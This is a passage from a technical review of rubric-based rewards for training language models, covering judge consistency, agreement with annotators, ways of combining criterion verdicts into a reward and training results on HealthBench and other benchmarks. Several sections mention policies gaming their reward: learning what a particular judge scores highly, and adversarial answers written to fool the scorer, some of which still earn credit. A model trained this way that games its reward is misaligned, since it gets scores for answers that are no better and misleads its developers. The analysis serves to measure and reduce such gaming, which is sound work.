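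Cole constructed two versions of an example from the MATH data. In one version the policy really improved, and in the other it got worse while a matching shift raised its scores. Each of the 2,187 possible combinations of three grades on seven criteria had the same probability in both versions, up to rounding error, and the reward was also the same. Yet the predicted accuracy of the two policies differed by 18.25 percentage points. Cole also searched answers from real training runs in four ways and found no such example. It is unknown whether ordinary training ever produces a policy like the one that got worse. Only outside evidence could show that it had, such as known correct answers, an independent judge or a person who reads the answers.

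### What to record and report

Cole recommends at least three grades, and *ResearchRubrics* found that judges and annotators agree less well on three than on two. Both can be right, because a middle grade can be noisy and still carry information. A developer can put off the choice by collecting verdicts on three grades, since it's possible to merge grades later but not to recover a distinction the judge never recorded.

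It therefore makes sense to store each rater's verdict on each criterion separately, at the finest level the raters used. A middle level also needs its own description. For the first criterion in the blood-thinner rubric, "partly met" could mean that the answer tells the family to speak to a doctor today but doesn't send the father to hospital. If nobody can write such a description, the criterion probably works better as one or two yes-or-no questions.

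A developer who merges levels should report the cutoff and whether anyone had seen the agreement figures before choosing it. Someone who tried all four pass marks on the ten answers and published only the best would report perfect agreement. The simplest safeguard is to publish the full table of how often each pair of scores occurred. A reader can use the five-by-five table for A and B to calculate every figure above, at every pass mark and with or without weights.

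Agreement between raters doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting, for each line of a checklist, how often the judge passes answers that should fail and fails answers that should pass. This requires trusted labels, but it is much more useful to a developer because one error can be worse than the other. On emergency assessment, for example, wrongly passing an answer is worse because it rewards dangerous advice, while wrongly failing one mostly wastes a good answer.

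A single reliability coefficient for the whole rubric is a poor substitute, because it depends on the answers as well as the judge. It equals the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.8 for a varied sample with a quality variance of 4, but 0.5 for a more uniform sample with a quality variance of 1, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* criticises one evaluation for treating values below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

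The same effect can make a judge look worse during training, as the policy's answers become more alike. Developers can check for this by having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of early answers. If the grades on those answers change, the judge's cutoffs have moved. If they stay the same while the grades on new answers rise, the answers have changed, and people need to read a sample to find out whether they are better.

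## Can a model judge apply a rubric consistently?

A judge's verdicts can differ from those of the people it stands in for. They can also change when it judges the same answer again, because a language model normally draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. For example, the answer that tells the family to phone the doctor straight away might pass the criterion on emergency assessment in three out of five identical calls.

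Recent models also give the same answer different scores when they judge it more than once. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three judges each scored the same 100 answers to PRBench's legal and financial tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total every time for 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%. Two changed verdicts can cancel out in a total, so the share of answers on which every verdict stayed the same may be lower.

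### Agreement with people

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, tested how well language models use financial data tools to answer questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. To check the judge, they had pairs of annotators score 90 samples of the models' work from 1 to 5, with 30 samples for each of three criteria:

| Criterion | Between two annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | Between the judge and the annotators' average (weighted kappa) |
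|---|---|---|
| Logical order of the steps | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| Relevance of the tool calls | 0.709 | 0.631 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.567 | 0.720 |

On final answers, the judge agreed with the annotators' average score better than the annotators agreed with each other. *What Users Cannot See* warns that this doesn't make the judge better than a person, because averaging removes the annotators' individual quirks. Suppose one annotator gives three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one gives them 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, 3 and 4. A judge that also gives 2, 3 and 4 agrees perfectly with the average, although it is a point away from each annotator on every answer. A third person of average strictness would match the average just as well.

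Something like this happened in *FinTrace*. The annotators' mean scores for final answers differed by 0.8 points for two of the three models they scored, and Cao and colleagues attribute the judge's higher figure to the averaging. The columns also use different statistics, and each figure is based on only 30 samples. A fairer test would compare the judge with each annotator separately, using the same statistic. With three or more annotators, researchers could also compare each annotator with the average of the others, then do the same for the judge.

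*FinTrace*'s criteria are broad, whereas a checklist reward depends on many narrow yes-or-no verdicts. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 such verdicts, each on whether a real answer meets one criterion taken from an instruction. To find cases on which judges disagree, the researchers had four models mark whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged each remaining criterion again and gave reasons. Cases on which they now agreed formed an easy set. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the reasons and decided, and the cases on which these two agreed formed a hard set.

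The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard cases. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0% on them and o3 84.8%, though o3's score is inflated because it helped to set the reference answers. Some of those answers are also wrong. People who checked 160 of them agreed with 85%, so a judge that always matched the people would score only about 85%. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary criteria, on which judges mostly agree, and all the models in it are older than GPT-6.

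Judges were relatively bad at checking whether an answer followed a required format or stayed in an assigned role. Some weaknesses were specific to one model. GPT-4o judged the order of items in an answer correctly only 61.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

### Wording, order and family

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. Chen and colleagues collect studies that found four such distortions:

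- Verdicts from safety judges shift with small changes in a rubric's wording, even when the behaviour they assess stays the same.
- Changing the order of the criteria in the prompt changes the scores.
- When the prompt lists the possible scores, judges favour certain positions in the list.
- Judges favour answers from their own model family, and pass some that fail, even when the criteria are fully objective.

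GRPO cancels any shift that a whole group shares, so a distortion harms GRPO training only when it affects some answers in a group more than others. For example, slightly stricter wording changes the verdict only for answers that had barely passed.

A judge's bias towards models from its own family matters more for a leaderboard, which compares models from different companies, than for a GRPO group, in which the same policy wrote every answer. With Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, the policy judges its own answers, and it could still prefer whichever answer in the group is closest to its usual style.

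*FinTrace* provides a small test of whether a judge favours its own model family. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself came second of 13 models, with an overall score of 0.750, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.737. When Cao and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, GPT-5.4 moved ahead by 0.734 to 0.731. This is consistent with slight favouritism, but differences this small could also be noise. The rest of the ranking hardly changed, partly because a program, not the judge, calculates three of the nine scores. The two judges differed in strictness, however. The average score for the correctness of Claude Opus 4.6's answers fell from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a developer who changes judges during training can't compare rewards from before and after.

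### Separating judge noise from real differences

Fixing the wording and the order of a prompt doesn't stop verdicts from varying at random. Yin and colleagues measure this variation by asking for several verdicts on each answer. Suppose that a judge assesses four answers about the father five times each, and returns "met" this often:

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
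| Advises emergency assessment | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The judge clearly distinguishes the answers on the first criterion, but its verdicts on the second are close to random. A single round of judging could hide this by returning "met, unmet, met, unmet" for the second criterion, and GRPO would then reinforce answers 1 and 3 because of noise.

To put a number on the difference, let *q* be the probability that the judge passes a particular answer on a particular criterion. The variance of a single verdict *v* across answers then has two parts:

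$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first part comes from stable differences between the answers, and the second is judge noise. With one verdict per answer, we can measure only their sum. With two or more, we can estimate the two parts separately by comparing verdicts on the same answer.

The share of the total variance that comes from stable differences is called φ (phi). It is an intraclass correlation, and it gives the reliability of a single verdict. Averaging *K* verdicts divides the noise by *K* but leaves the differences between answers as they are, so the reliability of the average is

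$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

Suppose the judge has about a 77% chance of passing each answer in one half of the set and about a 23% chance of passing each answer in the other half. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.075 comes from differences between the answers and 0.175 is noise, so φ, the reliability of one verdict, is 0.075/0.25 = 0.30. Averaging five verdicts reduces the noise variance to 0.175/5 = 0.035 and raises the reliability to 0.075/0.110 = 0.68. The formula gives the same result, 1.5/2.2.

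Seven verdicts would raise it only to 0.75. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, going from five verdicts to seven required 40% more judge calls, changed the final scores by at most 0.54 points, and lowered them in three of four comparisons.

### Dropping unreliable criteria from the reward

*RAR²* uses this calculation to decide which criteria count in each training step. The policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge returns five verdicts on each answer for each criterion. A statistical model uses the number of "met" verdicts per answer to estimate the probability that ρ is at least 0.5. When ρ is 0.5, the stable differences between answers are as large as the noise that remains after averaging. The criterion stays in the reward if the estimated probability is at least 0.55. Otherwise, the system drops it for all 16 answers and normalizes the reward by the weight of the remaining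 criteria.

With five verdicts, ρ reaches 0.5 when φ is 1/6. A criterion whose φ is clearly 0.3 is therefore kept, while one whose φ is clearly 0.1 is dropped because its ρ is only 0.36.

The system still keeps all the criteria if fewer than three answers have a complete set of verdicts, or if the rule would leave no positive weight in the rubric. It also keeps any criterion with a weight of at least 8 points, positive or negative. The weight exception ensures that an important safety requirement isn't dropped just because it is hard for the judge to assess, but it leaves that criterion's noise in the reward.

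The results depend heavily on setting the threshold at 0.55. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.7% on HealthBench with that threshold and 46.2% when no criteria were removed. A threshold of 0.40 removed only 1.6% of the criteria, and the model scored 46.7%. A threshold of 0.70 removed 25.8%, and the score fell to 44.6%, lower than with no criteria removed.

This is partly because the statistical model starts with a probability of (5/6)⁴, or 0.48, that a criterion is reliable enough, before any verdicts are taken into account. A threshold of 0.40 therefore keeps a criterion unless the verdicts count against it, while a threshold of 0.70 requires strong evidence in its favour, which 16 answers often can't provide. A developer with a different judge or group size would have to search for a suitable threshold again.

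### What the rule gained

Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen models on HealthBench, PRBench and a third set of professional tasks. The rule raised the average score by 3.09 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.66 points for the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with ungated rewards, which use every criterion. The ungated version also averaged five verdicts, so the gain comes from dropping criteria rather than from repeated judging. The choice of criteria also matters, because the smaller model's HealthBench score fell to 43.1% when the system removed the same share at random.

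gpt-oss-120b was the judge in both training and testing, so the higher scores could partly come from the trained model learning what that judge scores highly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because experts who did not know which model wrote each answer preferred the answer from the model trained with the rule in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the other answer in 9, with 19 ties. On PRBench, the count was 79 to 18, with 3 ties.

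Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. The definition of "unstable" is strict. A criterion counts as unstable even if the judge returns one dissenting verdict out of five on only five of the 16 answers and is unanimous on the rest. An unstable criterion can still be useful. If eight answers pass all five times and the other eight pass only once in five, the criterion clearly separates the two halves and easily stays in the reward. The rule therefore drops far fewer criteria than the 40% figure suggests. Even the harsher threshold of 0.70 removed only about a quarter.

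### A steady judge can still be wrong

Greedy decoding is a simpler way to get stable verdicts. The model always picks the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random, so repeated calls give nearly the same result. Yin and colleagues found that this made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it sampled its words and reasoned at length.

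A judge's verdicts can be reliable without being valid, and no amount of repeated judging can fix that. Suppose the first criterion is meant to require that the father go to hospital, but the judge accepts a phone call to the doctor every time. Its five verdicts would all agree and all be wrong. The formula for ρ would give this criterion the highest possible value, because the verdicts contain no noise, and the rule would keep it.

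Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures reproducibility, not correctness. They offer a comparison with experts as evidence that the remaining verdicts are also correct. On PRBench, experts agreed with 72.2% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts without the rule. With the rule, they agreed with 95.9% of its decisions, including decisions to drop a criterion.

The second figure is hard to accept as it stands. Confusions between pass and fail fell from 27.8% of cases to 1.8%, a drop of 26 points, but the rule removed only about 15% of cases and can't correct the verdicts it keeps. The experts' labels also varied with the judge being assessed, even though the answers and criteria were the same. The experts seem to have seen the judges' decisions, which may have influenced them. The blind comparison of answers is much better evidence.

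To test validity, a developer needs labels from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts. The labeled sample should include answers that get the same verdict from the judge every time, because repeated judging can't reveal mistakes in those verdicts.

### One criterion at a time, or all together?

On part of their benchmark, Pan and colleagues compared separate calls for each criterion with a single call for the whole checklist, with and without a written reason before each verdict:

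| How the judge works | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, no reasons | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria at once, with reasons | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call, no reasons | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, with reasons | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Judging each checklist item in a separate call raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 12 points, and having the judge write out its reasons raised it by 7 to 9. Separate calls probably help because a judge given a long list overlooks items or lets one verdict influence another.

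However, the way the benchmark was built exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. It contains only criteria on which models had disagreed when they marked whole checklists, so joint judging was bound to do badly. Separate judging was also bound to do well on the easy set, because the correct answers there are the verdicts models agreed on after looking at each criterion again. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary criteria.

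Another of their tests avoids this problem. Three judges marked answers by the same small model on an existing benchmark, CFBench. When they judged whole checklists without giving reasons, the model's score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. When they judged each item in a separate call and gave reasons, the score ranged from 62% to 74%. The judges agreed more, but the test can't show that they were right more often.

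Judging each criterion in a separate call is expensive. If a developer has 16 answers to a prompt and judges each one five times against a rubric of 17 criteria, this takes 1,360 calls, compared with 80 if each call covers the whole rubric.

A judge may not need a checklist at all. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) gave eight judge models checklists written by GPT-4o and measured whether the judges agreed better with people. They also tried using a checklist only when a judge had contradicted itself in ten attempts without one. This selective use significantly improved agreement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose the better of two answers, but it brought no significant improvement when they scored single answers from 1 to 5.

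They then removed items one at a time to see which ones helped. In checklists that had made agreement with people worse, about 40% of the items were harmful by this test, though most only slightly. This is weaker evidence against checklists than it sounds, because about half of the items would look harmful if removing an item only changed the score at random. When the researchers read a sample of these items, they found more than 85% usable, and most of those matched criteria that people had written. The human scores may be part of the problem, since the three experts who rated the single answers agreed poorly with one another (correlations of 0.35 and 0.52 on the two parts of the dataset).

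Furuhashi and colleagues' judges answered the checklist items and then gave their own overall verdict, which could ignore those answers. A checklist reward instead uses a formula to add up the answers, so a bad item always counts.

The strongest objection to splitting up a judgement concerns omissions. Chen and colleagues warn that judging small pieces makes it harder to notice what is missing from the whole, and cite an early version of a study by Xinran Zhang. The current version, Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, reaches a more precise conclusion. The judges compared an answer with a reference and decided whether it was supported, partly supported or unsupported. They split the answer into separate claims, judged it as a whole, or split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous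 questions for which half of the test answers leave out part of the reference, accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Splits the answer | Judges the whole answer | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Judging the whole answer worked better than splitting it into claims, because a list of the answer's claims can't include what the answer omits. Splitting the reference worked best, and a checklist is similar because it lists what a good answer should contain. The result therefore favours checklists for catching omissions that their author has foreseen. It doesn't show whether to ask about the items separately, because every design in the study used a single call.

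Checking against a list can also be too strict. Zhang relabelled 60 of the test answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. By this looser standard, splitting the reference into a list ranked last for all three judges. On answers that models wrote freely, this method accepted only 16% to 38% of those labelled complete, although some of those answers probably were incomplete.

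Since a checklist can't catch an omission that its author didn't foresee, a developer could add one question about the answer as a whole. The developer could then reserve the expensive separate calls for the criteria with the largest weights or the least stable verdicts. For the father on a blood thinner, the judge would assess the advice on emergency care in a separate call, check the remaining criteria together, and then look for anything important that the answer omits. None of these studies tests this combination.

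## How are verdicts combined into a reward, and does training on it work?

After the judge checks every criterion, the developer has to combine the verdicts into one number, and the choice of rule can change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose we add a fourth criterion, a warning against aspirin and ibuprofen, to the checklist for the father on a blood thinner. A short answer only tells the family to take him to an emergency department now, while a long answer covers everything on the checklist except that instruction.

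| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency assessment now | 3 | Met | Unmet |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 2 | Unmet | Met |
| Lists warning signs to watch for on the way | 1 | Unmet | Met |
| Warns against aspirin and ibuprofen | 1 | Unmet | Met |
| Weighted sum | | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The long answer scores higher under the weighted sum because the three smaller items together outweigh the emergency advice, even though the emergency advice has the largest weight. Raising that weight to 5 would rank this pair correctly (5/9 against 4/9), but a checklist with more minor items would need an even larger weight.

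### Other rules for the same verdicts

A judge can instead read the whole rubric and return one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. A judge that treats the emergency advice as decisive might give the short answer a 6 and the long one a 3. But in their experiments, the judge is only instructed to give lower scores to answers that violate several criteria. The short answer violates three and the long one violates one, so a judge that applies this instruction literally would rate the long answer higher. A single rating also doesn't show which criterion lowered the score.

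A veto removes this uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion essential or additional, and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the emergency advice is the only essential criterion, the long answer gets 0 and the short one keeps its 3/7. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, is milder. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion leads to a penalty score for one dimension of the rubric, but the other dimensions still count.

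With a veto, one mistaken verdict can reduce a good answer's reward to zero. Also, if every answer sampled for a prompt fails the essential criterion, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO, even though it most needs to improve on such prompts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping the criteria, so that an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the first three criteria form a group worth 6 and the warning about painkillers forms another worth 1. The long answer drops from 4/7 to 1/7, but the short answer drops to 0, and no other grouping of these four criteria puts it ahead either. Grouping does strengthen the incentive to repair the long answer, because adding the emergency advice now raises its reward by 6/7, compared with 3/7 under the weighted sum. The full method, ProRubric, also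 gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. An answer that triggers the clause earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* adjusts scores for dependencies between criteria before adding them up. For example, a family who isn't going to hospital has little use for a list of signs to watch for on the way. If the long answer loses the point for that list, the two answers tie at 3/7. The method needs a dependency graph for every rubric.

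The last option is to normalise the scores on each criterion before adding them. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) subtracts the group's average score on a criterion and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy has written eight answers. All but the long one advise emergency assessment, and half meet each of the other three criteria. The standard deviation is 0.33 for the first criterion and 0.5 for the others. The short answer's lead on the first criterion becomes 3/0.33, or about 9.1, and the long answer's lead on the other three becomes 4/0.5 = 8, so the short answer wins. If only half had advised emergency assessment, the short answer's lead on the first criterion would be 3/0.5 = 6, and the long answer would win again.

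Normalising therefore gives extra influence to any criterion on which one answer stands out, even a trivial one that the answer met by luck or was wrongly judged to meet. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* limits this risk by ignoring criteria with a reliability below 0.8 or scores that barely vary.

### When the judge returns a continuous score

Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of the judge's confidence, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". How much a criterion counts then depends on this confidence as well as on its stated weight. Suppose the warning about painkillers is easy to detect, and its score averages +8 when it is present and −8 when it is absent. The judge's confidence is lower for the advice on emergency assessment, which averages +2 when present and −1 when absent. With weights of 1 and 3, including the warning raises the reward by 16 on average,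 while including the emergency advice raises it by only 9.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap between the average scores for "met" and "unmet" the criterion's reward gain. They used the true labels, which a real training run wouldn't have, to rescale each criterion so that all the gains were equal. This made the rankings less accurate. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly in one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

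Fan and colleagues got better results by clipping the scores. They divide all the scores in a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, find each cluster's median, and move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Clipping limits how much a single very confident score can contribute, and it raised the share of correct rankings to 77.2%. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Mistral's WritingBench score, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones. The training experiment has no yes-or-no condition, so it doesn't show whether clipped scores are better than plain verdicts.

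In their ranking tests, Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so the long answer about the father would beat the other by three to one. They report that using the dataset's official importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, but a test that counts every criterion equally can't show whether those weights are useful.

### Why some criteria go to a program

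A judge's confidence matters less if a program can check the criterion. One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires an answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate. In Yu and colleagues' approach, a language model would extract the recommended dose from the answer, and a program would compare it with the target. A judge would still score whether the answer explains the danger of correcting too fast, returning 0, 0.5 or 1.

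Yu and colleagues built this system for questions about images, where an answer often contains both checkable values, such as a time or a position, and descriptions that need interpretation. The extractor isn't given the target value, so it can't copy that value and attribute it to the policy. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because a model that can work out the correct answer may fail to detect that the policy never gave it. The extractor must also return a value rather than a judgment, because if it returned "true" for "the answer advises emergency care", the program would only repeat that judgment.

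To test these precautions, the team scored 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. Most of the problems came from two of the four types of faulty answer: those that never state a final result and those written to fool the scorer.

| Set-up | Ordinary answers: accuracy | No final result: wrongly credited | Adversarial: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
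| Extractor sees the target | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The program makes a difference in training, because a policy that finds a way to get undeserved credit will use it more and more. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would not see this difference. Even the full system wrongly credits almost a fifth of the adversarial cases.

Before adding the scores, Yu and colleagues also stretch each criterion's scores within the group, since answers with one and with ten copying errors might both score above 0.9. This can make the veto reject an answer that had passed. If the pass threshold is 0.5 and three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on an essential criterion, stretching turns these into 0, 0.33 and 1. The middle answer then falls below the threshold and loses its whole reward because of the other answers' scores.

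The complete method improved a 30-billion-parameter Qwen vision model more than rewarding the final answer alone. The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training. Training on each of three datasets raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with final-answer rewards, and to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with rubrics. Yu and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The methods also differ in their criteria, scoring and aggregation, so the gain of about one point can't be attributed to the program alone.

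### *Rubrics as Rewards*

The best-known test of rubric rewards on text is by Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, once on about 20,000 medical prompts and once on about 20,000 science prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and gpt-4o-mini judged them. The explicit and implicit variants use a separate rubric for each prompt, while a third variant uses the same four equally weighted criteria every time (correct, complete, concise and helpful).

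The published abstract by Gunjal and colleagues reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over direct Likert rewards. An earlier version of the paper put the best gains at 28% and 13%, and gives these scores:

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Likert score, no reference answer | 24.9% | 34.1% |
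| Likert score, with reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Generic criteria | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The headline gains came from the implicit variant. The weighted sum did worse on both tests, and Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria better than fixed weights do. A Likert judge with a reference answer did almost as well as the implicit variant, as it also did in their comparison of rubric authors.

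Another weakness of the HealthBench result, shared with *RAR²*, is that gpt-4o-mini scored both the training and test answers, so the policies may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. The Likert policies were trained with the same judge, but not on its verdicts on individual criteria, which HealthBench uses for scoring.

GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because each question has one correct option. A script reads the chosen option, and GPT-4o is used only when the script can't find one. A policy can't raise its score just by writing answers that gpt-4o-mini rates highly, so the gain is evidence that training on rubrics can improve correctness. The evidence is limited because the test has only 198 questions, and the implicit variant's best lead over the plain Likert reward is about nine questions. Some variants' scores had a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points across repeated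 runs. The weighted sum showed no gain over the plain Likert reward. Only the science policies were tested on GPQA-Diamond, so the results don't show whether the medical answers improved.

The advantage also depends on the judge. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, implicit rubric rewards beat Likert rewards by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, by 2.6 with gpt-4o-mini, and by only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

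### Changing only the rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the rules more directly and tests the results with a judge that was not used in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts three times per rule. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and *appropriateness*, the score on physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The first three trained conditions below use identically worded criteria.

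| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the overall score beat the weighted sum. Changing the weights didn't help (appropriateness was 25.3). But every trained policy gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model, so a better combination rule only made the decline smaller. The rule also mattered less in science, where grouping the original criteria or using an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

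Grouping alone is not enough, as a test before training showed. When the researchers deleted the key recommendation from answers to 300 clinical cases, the reward fell by 0.9 points under the weighted sum and 0.8 under grouping. Just rewording an answer changed the reward by about 1 point. Under ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points, which is better but still a small penalty for leaving out the most important advice.

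### Turning checklist scores into preference pairs

A checklist score doesn't have to be precise if training only uses it to choose between two answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues sample two answers to each instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item, 25 times per item, and the team averages these scores. If an item has a program check, the result also counts towards its score. The team then treats the answer with the higher weighted average across items as the better one.

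They keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the policy doesn't write new answers during training. Once a pair is selected, the size of the difference between its two scores doesn't affect training. If the short and long answers about the father formed a pair, the weighted average would still label the long one as preferred.

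The team compared checklists with two ready-made reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge scoring answers without a checklist.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
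| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

The first two benchmarks test whether answers satisfy detailed constraints, and the other two compare models' answers to general requests. A fifth, IFEval, tests whether answers follow formatting instructions. Checklists raised the average score on it from 77.3 to 78.6, while the alternatives lowered it. Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved scores on all five.

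The paper's title is still too broad, because Skywork did better on both general benchmarks and was far ahead on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the judge that had no checklist is more convincing, because both conditions used the same model and number of scores. The checklist added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. It seems to help mainly when an instruction contains several requirements that a judge could miss when scoring on a general impression.

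The benefit also depends on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues began with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, checklist training left its Arena-Hard score almost unchanged (19.6 before, 19.4 after). Grading took about four days on eight H100 processors, while training took three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half and kept most of the gains, though results on FollowBench became less consistent.

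### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

All the sums so far rely on weights that someone chose in advance. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate from the verdicts themselves how much each criterion reveals about an answer. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows a model from educational testing in which exam questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones:

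$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ meets criterion } j) = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here *z* is the quality of the answer. The difficulty *b* is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination *a* measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and learns from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all of an answer's verdicts, given a normal prior centred on zero.

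RRT can separate answers with equal weighted sums. Suppose two criteria have the same weight and a discrimination of 1, but difficulties of 0 and 2. An answer that meets only the easier criterion and an answer that meets only the harder one both score 1/2 under the weighted sum. RRT gives them 0.43 and 0.62, because meeting the harder criterion is stronger evidence of quality. Failing a criterion also counts for more when the answer was likely to meet it. If the chance of meeting it was 90%, failing it counts nine times as strongly as meeting it.

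Which of the two answers about the father scores higher depends on the discriminations, not on the original weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1. Assuming an average answer has an even chance of meeting each criterion, the long answer scores higher if all four discriminations are 1, because it meets three criteria and the short answer meets one. If the discrimination is 2 for emergency assessment and 0.5 for each of the others, the short answer scores higher, by 2 to 1.5.

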